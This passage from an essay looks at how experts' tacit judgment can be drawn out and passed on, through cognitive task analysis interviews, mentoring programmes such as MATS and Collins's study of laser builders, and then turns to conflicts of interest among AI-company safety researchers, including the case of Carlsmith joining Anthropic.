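Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice and decide while they work. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) gives the example of a human resources director who has to reallocate resources when staff suddenly start working from home. An observer can see what the director decides and does next, but not which information or past experience led to the decision.

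The critical decision method is one of the most widely used versions. According to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*, he developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, during a project for the U.S. Army Research Institute on commanders who direct crews at fires.

### Going through one incident four times

The interviewer asks about one difficult incident rather than how the expert works in general. A fire commander asked to describe the job may recite the manual, but can rely on it less when explaining why they pulled a crew out of a particular building.

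Brown and colleagues describe four passes through the incident. The expert first picks a hard case in which their own decisions affected the outcome. They tell the story from start to finish while the interviewer mostly keeps quiet. The interviewer then checks whether anything important happened before the story began or after it ended.

On the second pass, the interviewer tells the story back and the expert corrects it. Together they draw a timeline and mark the points where the expert had to make a decision or came to understand the situation differently. In one study of emergency commanders, the interviewer asked which scenes a Hollywood film of the incident would need.

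Most of the new information should come from the third pass, when the interviewer asks about each of those points in detail. What were you looking at? Which piece of information mattered most? What were you trying to achieve, and did any of your goals conflict? Did the situation remind you of an earlier one? What else could you have done, and why didn't you?

In the last pass, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions about what a novice would have done in the same position, what the expert would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give someone facing a similar case. The question about novices is useful because experts may not think to mention what seems obvious to them, as Irving's suggestions did to him.

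The interviewer never asks the expert to prove that the decision was right. Brown and colleagues say it isn't the interviewer's job to judge that. This may reduce the pressure to invent arguments, since the interviewer responds to "it just looked wrong" by asking what it looked like instead of objecting. The interviewer must still know the field well enough to follow the answer.

### What nurses noticed about sick babies

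Nurses in neonatal intensive care often have to decide whether a baby is getting sick before anyone can be sure. An early study that used the method, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), asked how they recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of the bowel and kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. The early signs are subtle, and nearly all of them also appear in babies whose digestive systems are just immature.

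Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts, and five with one to three years in neonatal intensive care. Each interview took up to two hours. Militello first asked the nurses for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, then for a false alarm and a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. Asking about failures is a good safeguard, because people who describe only their successes make their intuition sound better than it is.

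The transcripts contained 117 points at which a nurse's view of a baby changed. For each one, Militello recorded what the nurse had noticed and how worried she was. The textbooks listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones, and mostly described the abdomen. The nurses also watched the rest of the baby, including its color, activity and pauses in breathing. When something looked odd, experienced nurses searched that baby's chart for another explanation.

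From these accounts, Militello put together a simple guide:

- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse start to suspect the disease and look for more signs.
- Two or more early bowel signs, together with signs of infection, usually make the nurse call a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop the baby's feeds.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discolored abdomen, means the baby needs attention immediately.

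This is encouraging if the goal is to get useful knowledge out of intuition. A new nurse can learn the guide in a few minutes, and it includes a combination of signs that the textbooks didn't give. But Militello didn't test whether nurses who learned it recognized the disease earlier. She also found few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses, and suggests that two years may be long enough to learn these strategies. If so, the interviews may have recovered what any competent nurse knows but missed what makes the best ones better.

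### What surgeons leave out

To measure how much experts omit, researchers need a list of what they could have said. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions.

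The same three people then gave interviews about the operation. They described 44% of the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% with prompting. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a similar advantage for another operation, inserting a shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70% more complete than surgeons' unaided recall, with and without a simulation.

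A skilled interviewer can get much more out of an expert than the expert volunteers, though in the airway study a third of the steps were still missing at the end. The 73% figure is uncertain because it comes from only three people and a list of five decisions. The researchers also seem to have built the list from interviews with other surgeons, so the study can show how much one expert forgets to mention that others can describe, but not how much no surgeon can describe.

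### Whether anyone learns from the answers

A better test is whether training based on the interviews improves novices' performance. Brown and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon, which combined 20 studies of such training and found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, the average person with this training would outperform about 81% of people who learned from other material. The benefit varied a lot with the method and the setting.

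*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021), a newer review, covers surgery alone, with 12 studies and 327 participants. Among surgical trainees, training based on cognitive task analysis improved knowledge of a procedure by 1.36 standard deviations and technical performance by 2.06, compared with conventional training. Effects this large are rare in education, and each estimate comes from only four trials. The reviewers had some concerns about bias, partly because they couldn't find the original study plans.

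It is also hard to say how much of the benefit came from unspoken knowledge. Several of the courses used purpose-built apps or web pages, and Edwards and colleagues partly credit the way the training divides an operation into clear steps. A trainee might do better with a well-organized course even if it contained nothing that experts usually forget to mention.

The two trials of technical performance that used only medical students found no clear benefit. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some experience of surgery before an expert's decisions make sense to them, which is another case of inferential distance. Similarly, a transcript of a senior alignment researcher explaining why a project failed might help someone with a year in the field much more than it helps a newcomer.

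People still use these interviews to build training. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) used them to model how people recognize sepsis, then turned the results into simulated cases for nursing students. Militello (2026), looking back on more than 30 years of this work, describes simplified methods for people with no background in cognitive psychology, so an alignment organization could try them without hiring a specialist.

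### Experts, memories and missing weights

Cognitive task analysis assumes that the person interviewed is an expert. This assumption is fairly safe for the nurses, even though managers chose them, because both managers and nurses soon learn which babies were sick. In alignment, an interviewer would have to choose people mostly by reputation. The eloquent astrologer in Larrick and Feiler's example could describe vivid cues and clear turning points, and a student could learn them all and still be unable to predict anything.

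Another weakness is that people may forget an incident or make up a better reason for what they did. Brown and colleagues accept this, but reply that the method isn't meant to establish exactly what happened or what the right decision was. That reply works for a psychologist developing a theory, but it helps a funder less if the funder wants to know whether a researcher's stated reasons are the real ones. Kulveit's worry about invented reasons applies to interviews too, even if a good interviewer makes such reasons less likely.

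Interviews are also better for finding out what an expert notices than how much each thing should count. Militello reported that a swelling belly came up at 8 of the 28 points where nurses were least worried, and at 9 of the 20 where they were slightly more worried. But how often nurses mention a sign doesn't show how strongly it indicates disease, because that depends on how often healthy babies have it, and people rarely tell stories about healthy babies.

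Suppose, with made-up figures, that 50 of every 1,000 babies on a ward get the disease and 40 of those 50 have a swelling belly first. The nurses' stories about sick babies would be the same in both of these cases:

- If 380 of the 950 healthy babies also have a swelling belly, a baby with the sign has a 40 in 420 chance of being sick, or about 10%.
- If only 95 healthy babies have it, the chance is 40 in 135, or about 30%.

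An experienced nurse may have a good sense of whether a sign in a baby is worrying, because she has seen hundreds of healthy babies. She could easily describe the sign to an interviewer and still be unable to say how much it worries her, or why.

### Interviews about research skill

Alignment researchers have interviewed one another about how to do research, though not usually in this way. In one project, a computer science graduate who wanted to do alignment research held structured interviews with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Lauro Langosco and one other researcher, and talked less formally with several more. The aim was to identify mistakes that a bright, technical person trying to learn quickly would make and either not notice or not be able to fix soon. This resembles the critical decision method's question about novices.

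The answers were about taste, paranoia about one's own results, and communication. Taste seemed to explain most of the gap between junior and senior researchers. The interviewer used a four-step proof to illustrate how a modest advantage at each step compounds. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing the right move at each step will complete the proof 41% of the time, compared with 13% for someone with a 60% chance.

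Paranoia about one's own evidence turned out to be easier to teach. Several people said that junior researchers read too much into their evidence, but that many stop doing so after one round of peer review. This result is useful because it distinguishes a habit people can learn through written advice from one that seems to take years.

But the write-up discusses the importance of taste much more than what people with taste notice. It describes taste as largely intuitive and recommends ways to practice it. The most specific evidence is the interviewer's memory of being stuck on some mathematics. The interviewer made more progress in an hour with a PhD student than in several hours alone, and a professor then took fifteen minutes to find an approach that worked. A critical decision interview would have started with this incident and asked the professor what in the problem suggested that approach.

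Chi Nguyen's case-study interview with Caspar Oesterheld about how to do conceptual research benefits from focusing on one person. An interview like this can show how a productive conceptual researcher works, but not whether their results are good.

### Asking about an abandoned project

An abandoned project makes a good subject for a critical decision interview. The researcher had to make a real choice, usually before the evidence was conclusive, and often has only a vague explanation for it. An interviewer could adapt the method like this:

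| Step | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Choose the incident | "Can you think of a project you dropped while other people still thought it was going well?" |
| Build a timeline | "When did you first have doubts? What did you work on that week?" |
| Find the decision points | "When could you have gone either way? When had you really made up your mind?" |
| Ask about cues, goals and alternatives | "What was on your screen? What would you have expected to see if the idea were right? What else did you consider trying?" |
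| Ask about a novice | "What would a new PhD student have concluded from the same results?" |
| Change the facts | "Which result would have persuaded you to give it another month?" |

Suppose a researcher named Nadia spent four months on a tool for detecting when a language model is lying. The tool reads the model's internal activity and classifies each statement as honest or dishonest. It was right 94% of the time, but she gave up on it. When colleagues ask why, she says it didn't feel like it was going anywhere.

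The timeline shows that her doubts began in the sixth week, two months before she stopped. When the interviewer asks what she was looking at, she remembers a graph of the tool's accuracy at different layers of the network and says the line was too flat. If the tool were detecting lies, she would have expected it to do badly on the earliest layers, which mostly track individual words, and better on later ones. It did almost equally well on all of them, so she suspected it was responding to the wording of the dishonest statements. She thinks a new student would have seen the 94% accuracy and started writing the paper.

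Nadia's colleagues can now look for a flat line in their own results. They can also test her suspicion by rewriting the honest and dishonest statements so that the wording no longer reveals which are which. If the tool still works, Nadia was wrong about the flat line, and she has learned something about her own intuition.

Interviewing researchers has an advantage over interviewing fire commanders, because researchers leave dated records. Nadia's experiment logs and messages would show whether she made that graph in week six and whether she said anything about it then. If she first mentioned the flat line a month after she quit, it may be a reason she came up with later. Even an accurate record can't show everything she was thinking, but it would expose some of the tidy explanations that people form afterward.

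The interviewer should also follow Militello and ask about mistakes. Nadia could describe a project she continued for too long and one she dropped that someone else later made work. The second kind is probably rare, because most abandoned projects stay abandoned and nobody learns whether they would have worked with another month.

All this would show why Nadia stopped working on one tool. Her choice to study lying models would be much harder to examine, because researchers rarely make such choices and can't settle them by looking at a graph. Medical researchers have also had less practice examining rare choices. Among their studies using cognitive task analysis, 64 looked at routine events, 13 at challenging ones and three at rare ones.

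### Learning judgment from choices

An interviewer could also infer how much a cue counts from people's choices. The interviewer could write 40 short descriptions of projects, varying details such as the shape of Nadia's graph, the size of the effect and whether anyone had repeated the result. Nadia would say how likely she was to continue with each one. If a flat line lowered her answer by 30 percentage points on average and a failure to repeat the result lowered it by 10, the interviewer would learn that the flat line mattered more to her, which she might not have been able to say herself.

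A language model could learn from the same kind of data, and from many more cases than a person could analyze by hand. But it is hard to decide whose choices it should learn. The AI safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study barely agreed on which experiments were better, so a model that learned from all of them would have little shared judgment to reproduce. A model that learned from one respected researcher could copy that person's taste quite well, including the parts that are wrong.

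Training on results avoids this problem. In "Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models" (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and recorded which had worked better. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. On pairs about language processing, the system picked the better idea 64.4% of the time, while human experts did so 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing.

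That result counts against the view that experienced researchers can reliably sense what will work, at least when they judge from short descriptions of other people's ideas. The system also did better than chance on unpublished ideas, with 63.6% accuracy, which suggests that there was something to learn. Models without this training did no better than guessing, but they are now more than a year old, and current models may need less of it.

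Like AlphaGo's network, this kind of system would give a funder a prediction but not necessarily the reason for it. Unlike Nadia, it could answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. Researchers could change one detail of a proposal at a time to see which changes affect the prediction, then run experiments to check whether those details really matter.

This approach needs results to learn from, however. Thousands of papers report which of two methods scored higher on a benchmark, but alignment agendas have no such record, so a model choosing an agenda would have to copy researchers instead.

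## Whether research taste can be passed on by working together

Newcomers to alignment also have to copy researchers, because they have few results of their own to learn from. Someone who works alongside an experienced researcher for a few months sees many decisions that an interviewer would never ask about. If taste spreads this way, the field might not need to write much of it down. But newcomers could also pick up a mentor's mistakes without either person noticing.

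### Learning taste from scarce data

Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers. In May 2025 he wrote that people mostly learn research taste, though talent helps. He uses the term for decisions throughout a project, including which of many messy findings to present to readers.

He breaks taste down into four ingredients:

- Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that an explanation is too simple.
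- A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of the field, which a researcher can use to explain a feeling or overrule it.
- The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter, what people have already tried and what would count as new.
- Conviction is enough belief in a direction to keep going through setbacks.

Intuition is the hardest of these to put into words. Researchers can write down much of the framework and the strategic picture, as Nanda has done for interpretability.

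He compares training intuition to training a neural network, which starts with poor guesses and needs many examples to improve. Researchers get little feedback on whether a project was a good idea, and it arrives slowly. A mentor can give them feedback straight away.

Nanda therefore suggests that students write down their questions before each meeting and predict the mentor's answers and reasons. When an answer surprises them, they ask what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. They then repeat the reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. Students can also score a list of project ideas out of ten before looking at the mentor's scores, then discuss the biggest gaps.

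Suppose a student has found a way to make a small language model's answers more cheerful. She plans to ask her mentor whether to try it on a larger model next, and predicts that he will say yes. He tells her to read 30 of the answers first, because scores like hers often go up when a model just repeats happy words. She restates this as a rule that you should always read the outputs before moving to a larger model. He corrects her, saying he wouldn't bother if the next experiment were quick, but this one would take a week.

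If a mentee predicts five of her mentor's answers a week, she will have 60 to learn from after 12 weeks. In the same time she might finish one project, and not know for another year whether it was worth doing. But she is learning her mentor's judgment, which improves her own only where he is right.

Nanda also warns that people usually become confident in their research ideas well before the ideas are good. He doesn't want them to lose all that confidence, because it keeps them working. He suggests that they write down why they expect an exciting idea to succeed, pursue it, and see where it fails. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that a few failures help a lot.

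This is advice from one experienced mentor. Nanda doesn't compare students who make these predictions with students who simply ask.

### How MATS trains researchers

MATS arranges this kind of mentoring on a large scale. It supported more than 500 researchers between late 2021 and January 2026, according to MATS (2026). About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers.

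MATS gives applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who want to do experimental work may also take tests of coding and research taste. Applicants who pass then apply to particular mentors, who often interview them or set further tests. Mentors and applicants rank each other, and MATS matches them using both lists. Mentors' preferences therefore influence who joins the next group of researchers before any teaching starts.

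Most MATS fellows spend the main program, usually 12 weeks, on an independent project that they plan with their mentor. Research managers meet most fellows weekly to help with strategy and stalled projects, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*. Fellows write a research plan and present a poster at the end. About 75% continue for another six to twelve months. When deciding who can stay, MATS considers the mentor's endorsement and blind reviews of the plan and poster.

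Nanda, who mentors at MATS, was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in could make. He says people new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of starting with him. But he also says a good mentor suggests ideas to beginners so that they can skip the hardest skill, coming up with their own. A beginner's first paper may therefore show the mentor's taste more than the beginner's.

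### Jobs, papers and judgment

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the program has produced more than 215 publications in four years. These are impressive career figures, but they don't show how many alumni would have found similar jobs without the program. That could be quite a few, since MATS selects from a large pool of people who already want to do this work.

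In a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. The most common answer, chosen by 32 people, was better research or technical skill. But 30 chose a stronger résumé, 24 chose professional connections and 21 chose a reference from their mentor, all of which could help someone get a job without improving their judgment. Only 123 alumni responded, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to do so.

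Mentors' ratings don't settle the question either. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. None of these scores specifically measures whether a fellow can choose a good problem. The four scores are also so strongly correlated that MATS thinks they mostly reflect one overall impression. MATS asked mentors of an earlier cohort to rate research taste, but left the results out of its public report to keep it short.

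Even a good rating of a fellow's taste at the end of the program wouldn't show how much they had on arrival. MATS could find out more by giving fellows its research-taste test again with a new scenario, and giving the same test to people on the waiting list, which had about 63 people for summer 2026. If the fellows improved more than the people on the waiting list, the program probably taught them something. Somebody would still have to check whether people who do well on the test choose better projects.

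### The laser that nobody could build from an article

Studies of other sciences give better evidence that people can pass on a skill without fully explaining it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins followed seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and articles about it soon appeared.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser using written sources alone, though several had tried. The British laboratories learned by visiting or phoning people who had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with them. Many failed on their first attempt even after a visit, and had to go back. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed too.

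In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later described one detail the articles left out. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited another laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

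Western physicists had similar trouble repeating Russian measurements on sapphire. The Russians hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread greased with pig fat, but the exact method was too subtle to describe. The Western researchers succeeded only after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow.

The laser articles fell short both because some of the knowledge was tacit and because their authors held information back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles never included enough for anyone else to build the laser. A more thorough article, which might have been enough, appeared later with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, and began by phoning the authors to check that the measurements were right.

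The laser builders could also tell whether they had learned the skill by checking whether their laser worked. A student who learns from a mentor how to choose an alignment agenda has no such clear test.

### Students of future prizewinners

Large studies of scientists' careers come closer to measuring taste, because people who win major prizes have usually chosen important problems. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used records of 37,157 scientists to ask whether a mentor's skill at work on important problems helps their students.

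Talented students tend to find talented mentors, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of mentoring. Ma and colleagues therefore matched mentors who later won a prize with mentors who had been similar until then on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. They looked at the future winners' students who had graduated before the prize.

These students were 5.2 times as likely to win prizes themselves as the other mentors' students. After adjusting for differences such as the students' own citations and coauthors, the researchers estimated that these students were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize and 1.4 times as likely to join the National Academy of Sciences.

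The future winners' students didn't look better at the start. Both groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. For about ten years the future winners' students had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37 for the other students, and then they overtook them.

Students can know things about a mentor that aren't in any database. They might hear that a professor has excellent taste long before the professor wins a prize. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that most of the American Nobel laureates in one set of interviews had been quite selective in choosing a mentor. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won. Students with the judgment to recognize such a mentor might have done prizewinning work anyway.

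Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. They estimate that a student who wrote every paper with their mentor would have about one-fifth the odds of winning a prize compared with a student who wrote none with them. Good mentors may pass on a way of choosing problems that students can apply to other topics, or the best students may become independent sooner.

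A mentor's famous students can also give a misleading impression, because they are the ones who stayed in academia. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025) reports that people who trained in larger groups were less likely to stay, but performed better if they did. Students of more productive mentors were also less likely to stay.

### When the mentor is wrong

One laboratory that taught others to build the laser gave them equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the false impression that they had to machine the electrodes very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

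A student who learns by predicting her mentor can acquire false beliefs in the same way. Suppose he is right about 70% of yes-or-no decisions. If she learns to predict him perfectly, she will be wrong about the same 30%, but by the standard of the exercise she will have nothing left to learn.

Nanda himself warns that many mentors aren't great researchers and may have bad taste. Good mentors also change their minds. Nanda has become much less hopeful about fully reverse engineering AI models, so a student who learned to predict his views a few years ago may be more hopeful about it than he now is.

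If many students learn from a few mentors, the field can become narrower. MATS reported that 52% of presentations in its winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability. One reader of that report worried that the choice of mentors and fellows favored people who wanted to join the companies building the largest models, and that MATS was slow to respond to growing interest in policy. MATS now has seven tracks, including theory, policy and biosecurity, which should help.

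Fellows also need something to show employers. One MATS mentor spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety and produced only a few blog posts. The mentor valued the experience but thought that projects with easily visible results would help fellows' careers more. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking.

### Who gets a mentor

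People without a mentor miss whatever mentors don't write down. MATS, a mentoring program, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. It covers housing and travel, and about half of its fellows come from outside the United States, so the main barrier is the number of places. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to increase that number (MATS, 2026).

Some people also don't fit what mentors want. One applicant who was new to AI and couldn't code had a very hard time finding a mentor who would let a fellow simply think, write and get criticism until they had an idea worth pursuing.

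The laser builders depended heavily on whom they knew. Eleven of the 12 contacts through which laboratories learned to build early versions involved some other connection, such as a shared employer, a history of exchanging information or, in one case, someone having been best man at a wedding. Laboratories that saw each other as competitors let visitors look around and answered their questions, but didn't volunteer anything. One scientist told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

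A newcomer may not need a famous mentor. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) covers 250,838 pairs of advisors and students at American universities. Students of early-career advisors published more than students of late-career advisors, and had 27.5% higher odds of getting a faculty job in the United States within five years. Nanda advises people looking for a mentor to email a paper's first author instead of its most senior one, who probably has less time.

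Hong and colleagues found that senior advisors' students had a slight advantage in producing disruptive research, which later papers tend to cite in place of earlier work. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for how disruptive the advisors' own research was. Students may learn this kind of originality from advisors who have it, or original students may seek out such advisors.

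### Second opinions and early results

A second mentor can help a student notice the first one's mistakes. Suppose she has two mentors who are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 58% of yes-or-no decisions, and when they agree they will be right about 84% of the time. They will disagree on the other 42%, which is where she most needs evidence of her own. But if both mentors learned from the same person and make all the same mistakes, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time.

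There is some evidence that having more than one mentor helps. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) covers more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields. Those who had several PhD supervisors went on to supervise more students themselves. But those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to supervise either many students or none.

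In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018), Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues found that biomedical researchers were more likely to succeed if they combined ideas from their graduate and postdoctoral mentors. Academic success, like the number of students someone supervises, is only a rough measure of judgment.

Students can also check a mentor's advice against results. Nanda recommends that beginners start with projects lasting one to five days, then move on to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint they review what went wrong and switch to something else unless the project is going very well. If a student writes down her own prediction and her mentor's before each experiment, she will soon have a record of when he was wrong. But neither of them will learn within a few weeks whether they chose the right agenda.

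### Giving reasons to one student at a time

Nanda's version of apprenticeship depends on explicit reasoning, although apprenticeship can sound like an alternative to it. His students predict a mentor's answer and the reasons for it, ask about anything surprising, and paraphrase the explanation so that the mentor can correct them. Few authors check a reader's understanding so carefully. The mentor gives reasons slowly, one decision at a time, and usually to one person.

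Kulveit's worry about invented reasons still applies. A mentor who has a good feeling about an experiment may make up an explanation when a student asks for one, and the student may paraphrase it perfectly. She can test the explanation by using it to predict what he will say about the next few experiments. If her predictions keep failing, he is probably relying on something else.

Students are also well placed to turn tacit knowledge into written advice. Once somebody had noticed that the laser's wire was too long, explaining the problem took only a sentence or two. MATS fellows could list the times their mentors surprised them, with the reasons the mentors gave, and publish the most useful examples. People without a mentor could then try to predict the mentors' answers, and other mentors could say which ones they think are wrong.

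## Whether stated reasoning exposes conflicts of interest at AI companies

Newcomers learn to predict their mentors' answers, and many of these mentors work at AI companies, as Nanda does at Google DeepMind. The companies make money from the systems the mentors study. If a mentor's job has biased his views, a student who can repeat his reasons perfectly may have picked up the bias too.

Advocates of the explicit-reasoning norm hope that written arguments make bias from conflicts of interest easier to find. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea on people who bargain, audit accounts or give paid advice. In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith explained at length why he was joining Anthropic, which gave alignment researchers a detailed case from their own field to debate.

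### What safety researchers stand to gain or lose

AI companies give their researchers a large fraction of their pay in shares. In late 2025 one forum reader estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year.

Suppose a safety researcher holds $3 million of her company's shares, and her team has to decide whether to recommend delaying a new model by six months. If the delay would lower the share price by 10%, recommending it could cost her $300,000.

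OpenAI's staff have had a large financial stake in the company. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Google pays its AI researchers partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet, which also earns a great deal from search advertising. A delay to one AI model would therefore probably cost a Google researcher less than it would cost someone at a company that sells little except AI.

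Money may not be the strongest influence. An Anthropic employee on a forum listed several others, including a stable, high-status job, a social circle inside the industry, the wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of inside knowledge. Many researchers also enjoy working with the most advanced models. Selling shares removes none of these influences. Someone who concluded that safety work at AI companies does more harm than good would still have to give up that work and tell some friends that theirs is harmful.

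### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led worldview investigations, to help write the model spec for Claude, Anthropic's AI. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, and he wanted to see firsthand the problems he had written about from a distance.

He himself raised the important objection that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its spec, in which case a better spec won't help much. He replied that an AI could also cause a catastrophe while following its spec, and that the spec's contents may affect how well developers can get a model to obey it.

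He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because a leading AI company can do things that outsiders can't, such as safety research on the newest models. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. His footnotes add that this comparison could mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist, and that he distrusts predictions that the company will act well when doing so would cripple its business.

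The rest of the post includes claims that are unflattering to his employer. He wrote that companies like Anthropic are building a technology with a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thought a wiser world would not currently let any company try to build it. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so the company at least tolerated these statements.

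Because he gave his reasons, critics could be specific. One reader on the EA Forum thought the post made a full case against taking the job and then concluded the opposite. The reader accused him of "tying himself in knots". Another replied that he simply weighed the arguments differently. When the first reader checked, 16 people had voted to disagree with the accusation and three had voted to agree.

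The same critic also raised the option of opposing the companies by working for an international treaty, which Carlsmith hadn't discussed for himself. Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. Readers could see where the argument had a gap but couldn't check the reasoning he left out.

Others compared his stated beliefs with his actions. One asked why he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, since he supported restraint. He answered that he might still sign, but was unsure about its condition that superintelligence must have strong public support. Another asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race, since he had written in the post only that such a time might come.

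None of this could show whether the job had influenced the weight he gave each argument. A small bias is easy to hide, even from oneself, when a conclusion depends on many rough estimates. Suppose someone estimates a job's value by multiplying five uncertain quantities, such as the chance of influencing a decision and how much that decision matters. If each estimate is 15% too high, a critic might find all five reasonable, but the result would be about twice what it should be (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01).

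Comparisons with imaginary worlds leave even more room for bias. *What just happened?* argues that people can easily invent reasons why their research makes a difference, because the future could go so many ways that they can focus on the possibilities that suit them. It describes this as a particular problem inside AI companies. Carlsmith makes such a comparison when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. He warns readers about the comparison in his footnotes, but nobody can rerun the industry to see who is right.

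### The argument over equity

Carlsmith wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. One reader asked why he would take shares at all. The reader argued that someone who helps evaluate Claude's character should not lose a fortune if the evaluation finds that the company ought to stop.

He agreed that the conflict was real. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually, both because he could donate it and because it would give him security, freedom to choose later jobs, and money for his family. He planned to accept the shares for now and perhaps give them up later. He was candid about the personal benefits, since he could have mentioned only the donations.

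The Anthropic employee who had listed the other pressures also held shares, but thought they had very little effect. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. The employee didn't remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money, and believed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects someone's views at least ten times as much as the shares do.

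Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the incentive, as the employee acknowledged. Anthropic matches some donations, and for relatively early employees it gives three shares' worth for each share they donate, up to half of their equity. If such an employee pledges shares worth $1 million and the match rises and falls with the share price, the charities stand to receive $4 million that depends on the company's value. A person who cares deeply about those charities could then have a stronger reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The employee answered that colleagues would give enormous sums to similar causes anyway, so one person's shares hardly changed that incentive.

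Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so the employee not having thought about the money was poor evidence that it hadn't influenced them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take an insider's word, but still felt sure.

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people looked for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, but judged other people by what they did. Someone who looks inward and finds no thought of money will sincerely report no bias, even if there is one. So the employee's memory and the reader's doubt don't show whether the employee was biased.

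The participants also disagreed about how owning shares affects the credibility of a warning. A safety researcher who says a model is dangerous might seem more believable if the warning costs her money. Another commenter thought this might be true for colleagues, who own shares too, but not for the public, since many people assume AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

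### Outside researchers have interests too

People who criticize AI companies also have reasons to prefer some conclusions. A nonprofit that warns about AI raises money from people who are worried about it. A mathematician who decides that alignment needs new mathematics has a reason to keep doing what she does best, and so does an experimenter who decides that it needs more experiments. Either might also lose friends by changing sides.

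On one forum, a critic complained that you could roughly guess an AI safety group's results from its opinions, and suggested that this might be "motivated research". Someone replied that there is no clean line between motivated research and other research. That seems right, since everyone chooses experiments with some expectation of what they will find. It would be better to ask whether the group would publish a result that embarrassed it.

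In the discussion of Carlsmith's post, one reader accepted that friends may distort people's judgment more than shares do, but drew the opposite conclusion to the Anthropic employee's. The reader argued that people at AI companies should refuse the shares and also have a plan for resisting their friends' views. The reader thought pessimists needed such a plan too, but considered it reasonable to demand more of people whose company might cause a catastrophe.

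That difference in power is a good reason not to assume that the two sides' interests cancel out. An outside critic who exaggerates a danger may waste a funder's money or help delay a useful product, whereas a company researcher who understates one may help release the product that poses it.

### What a stake does to people's reasoning

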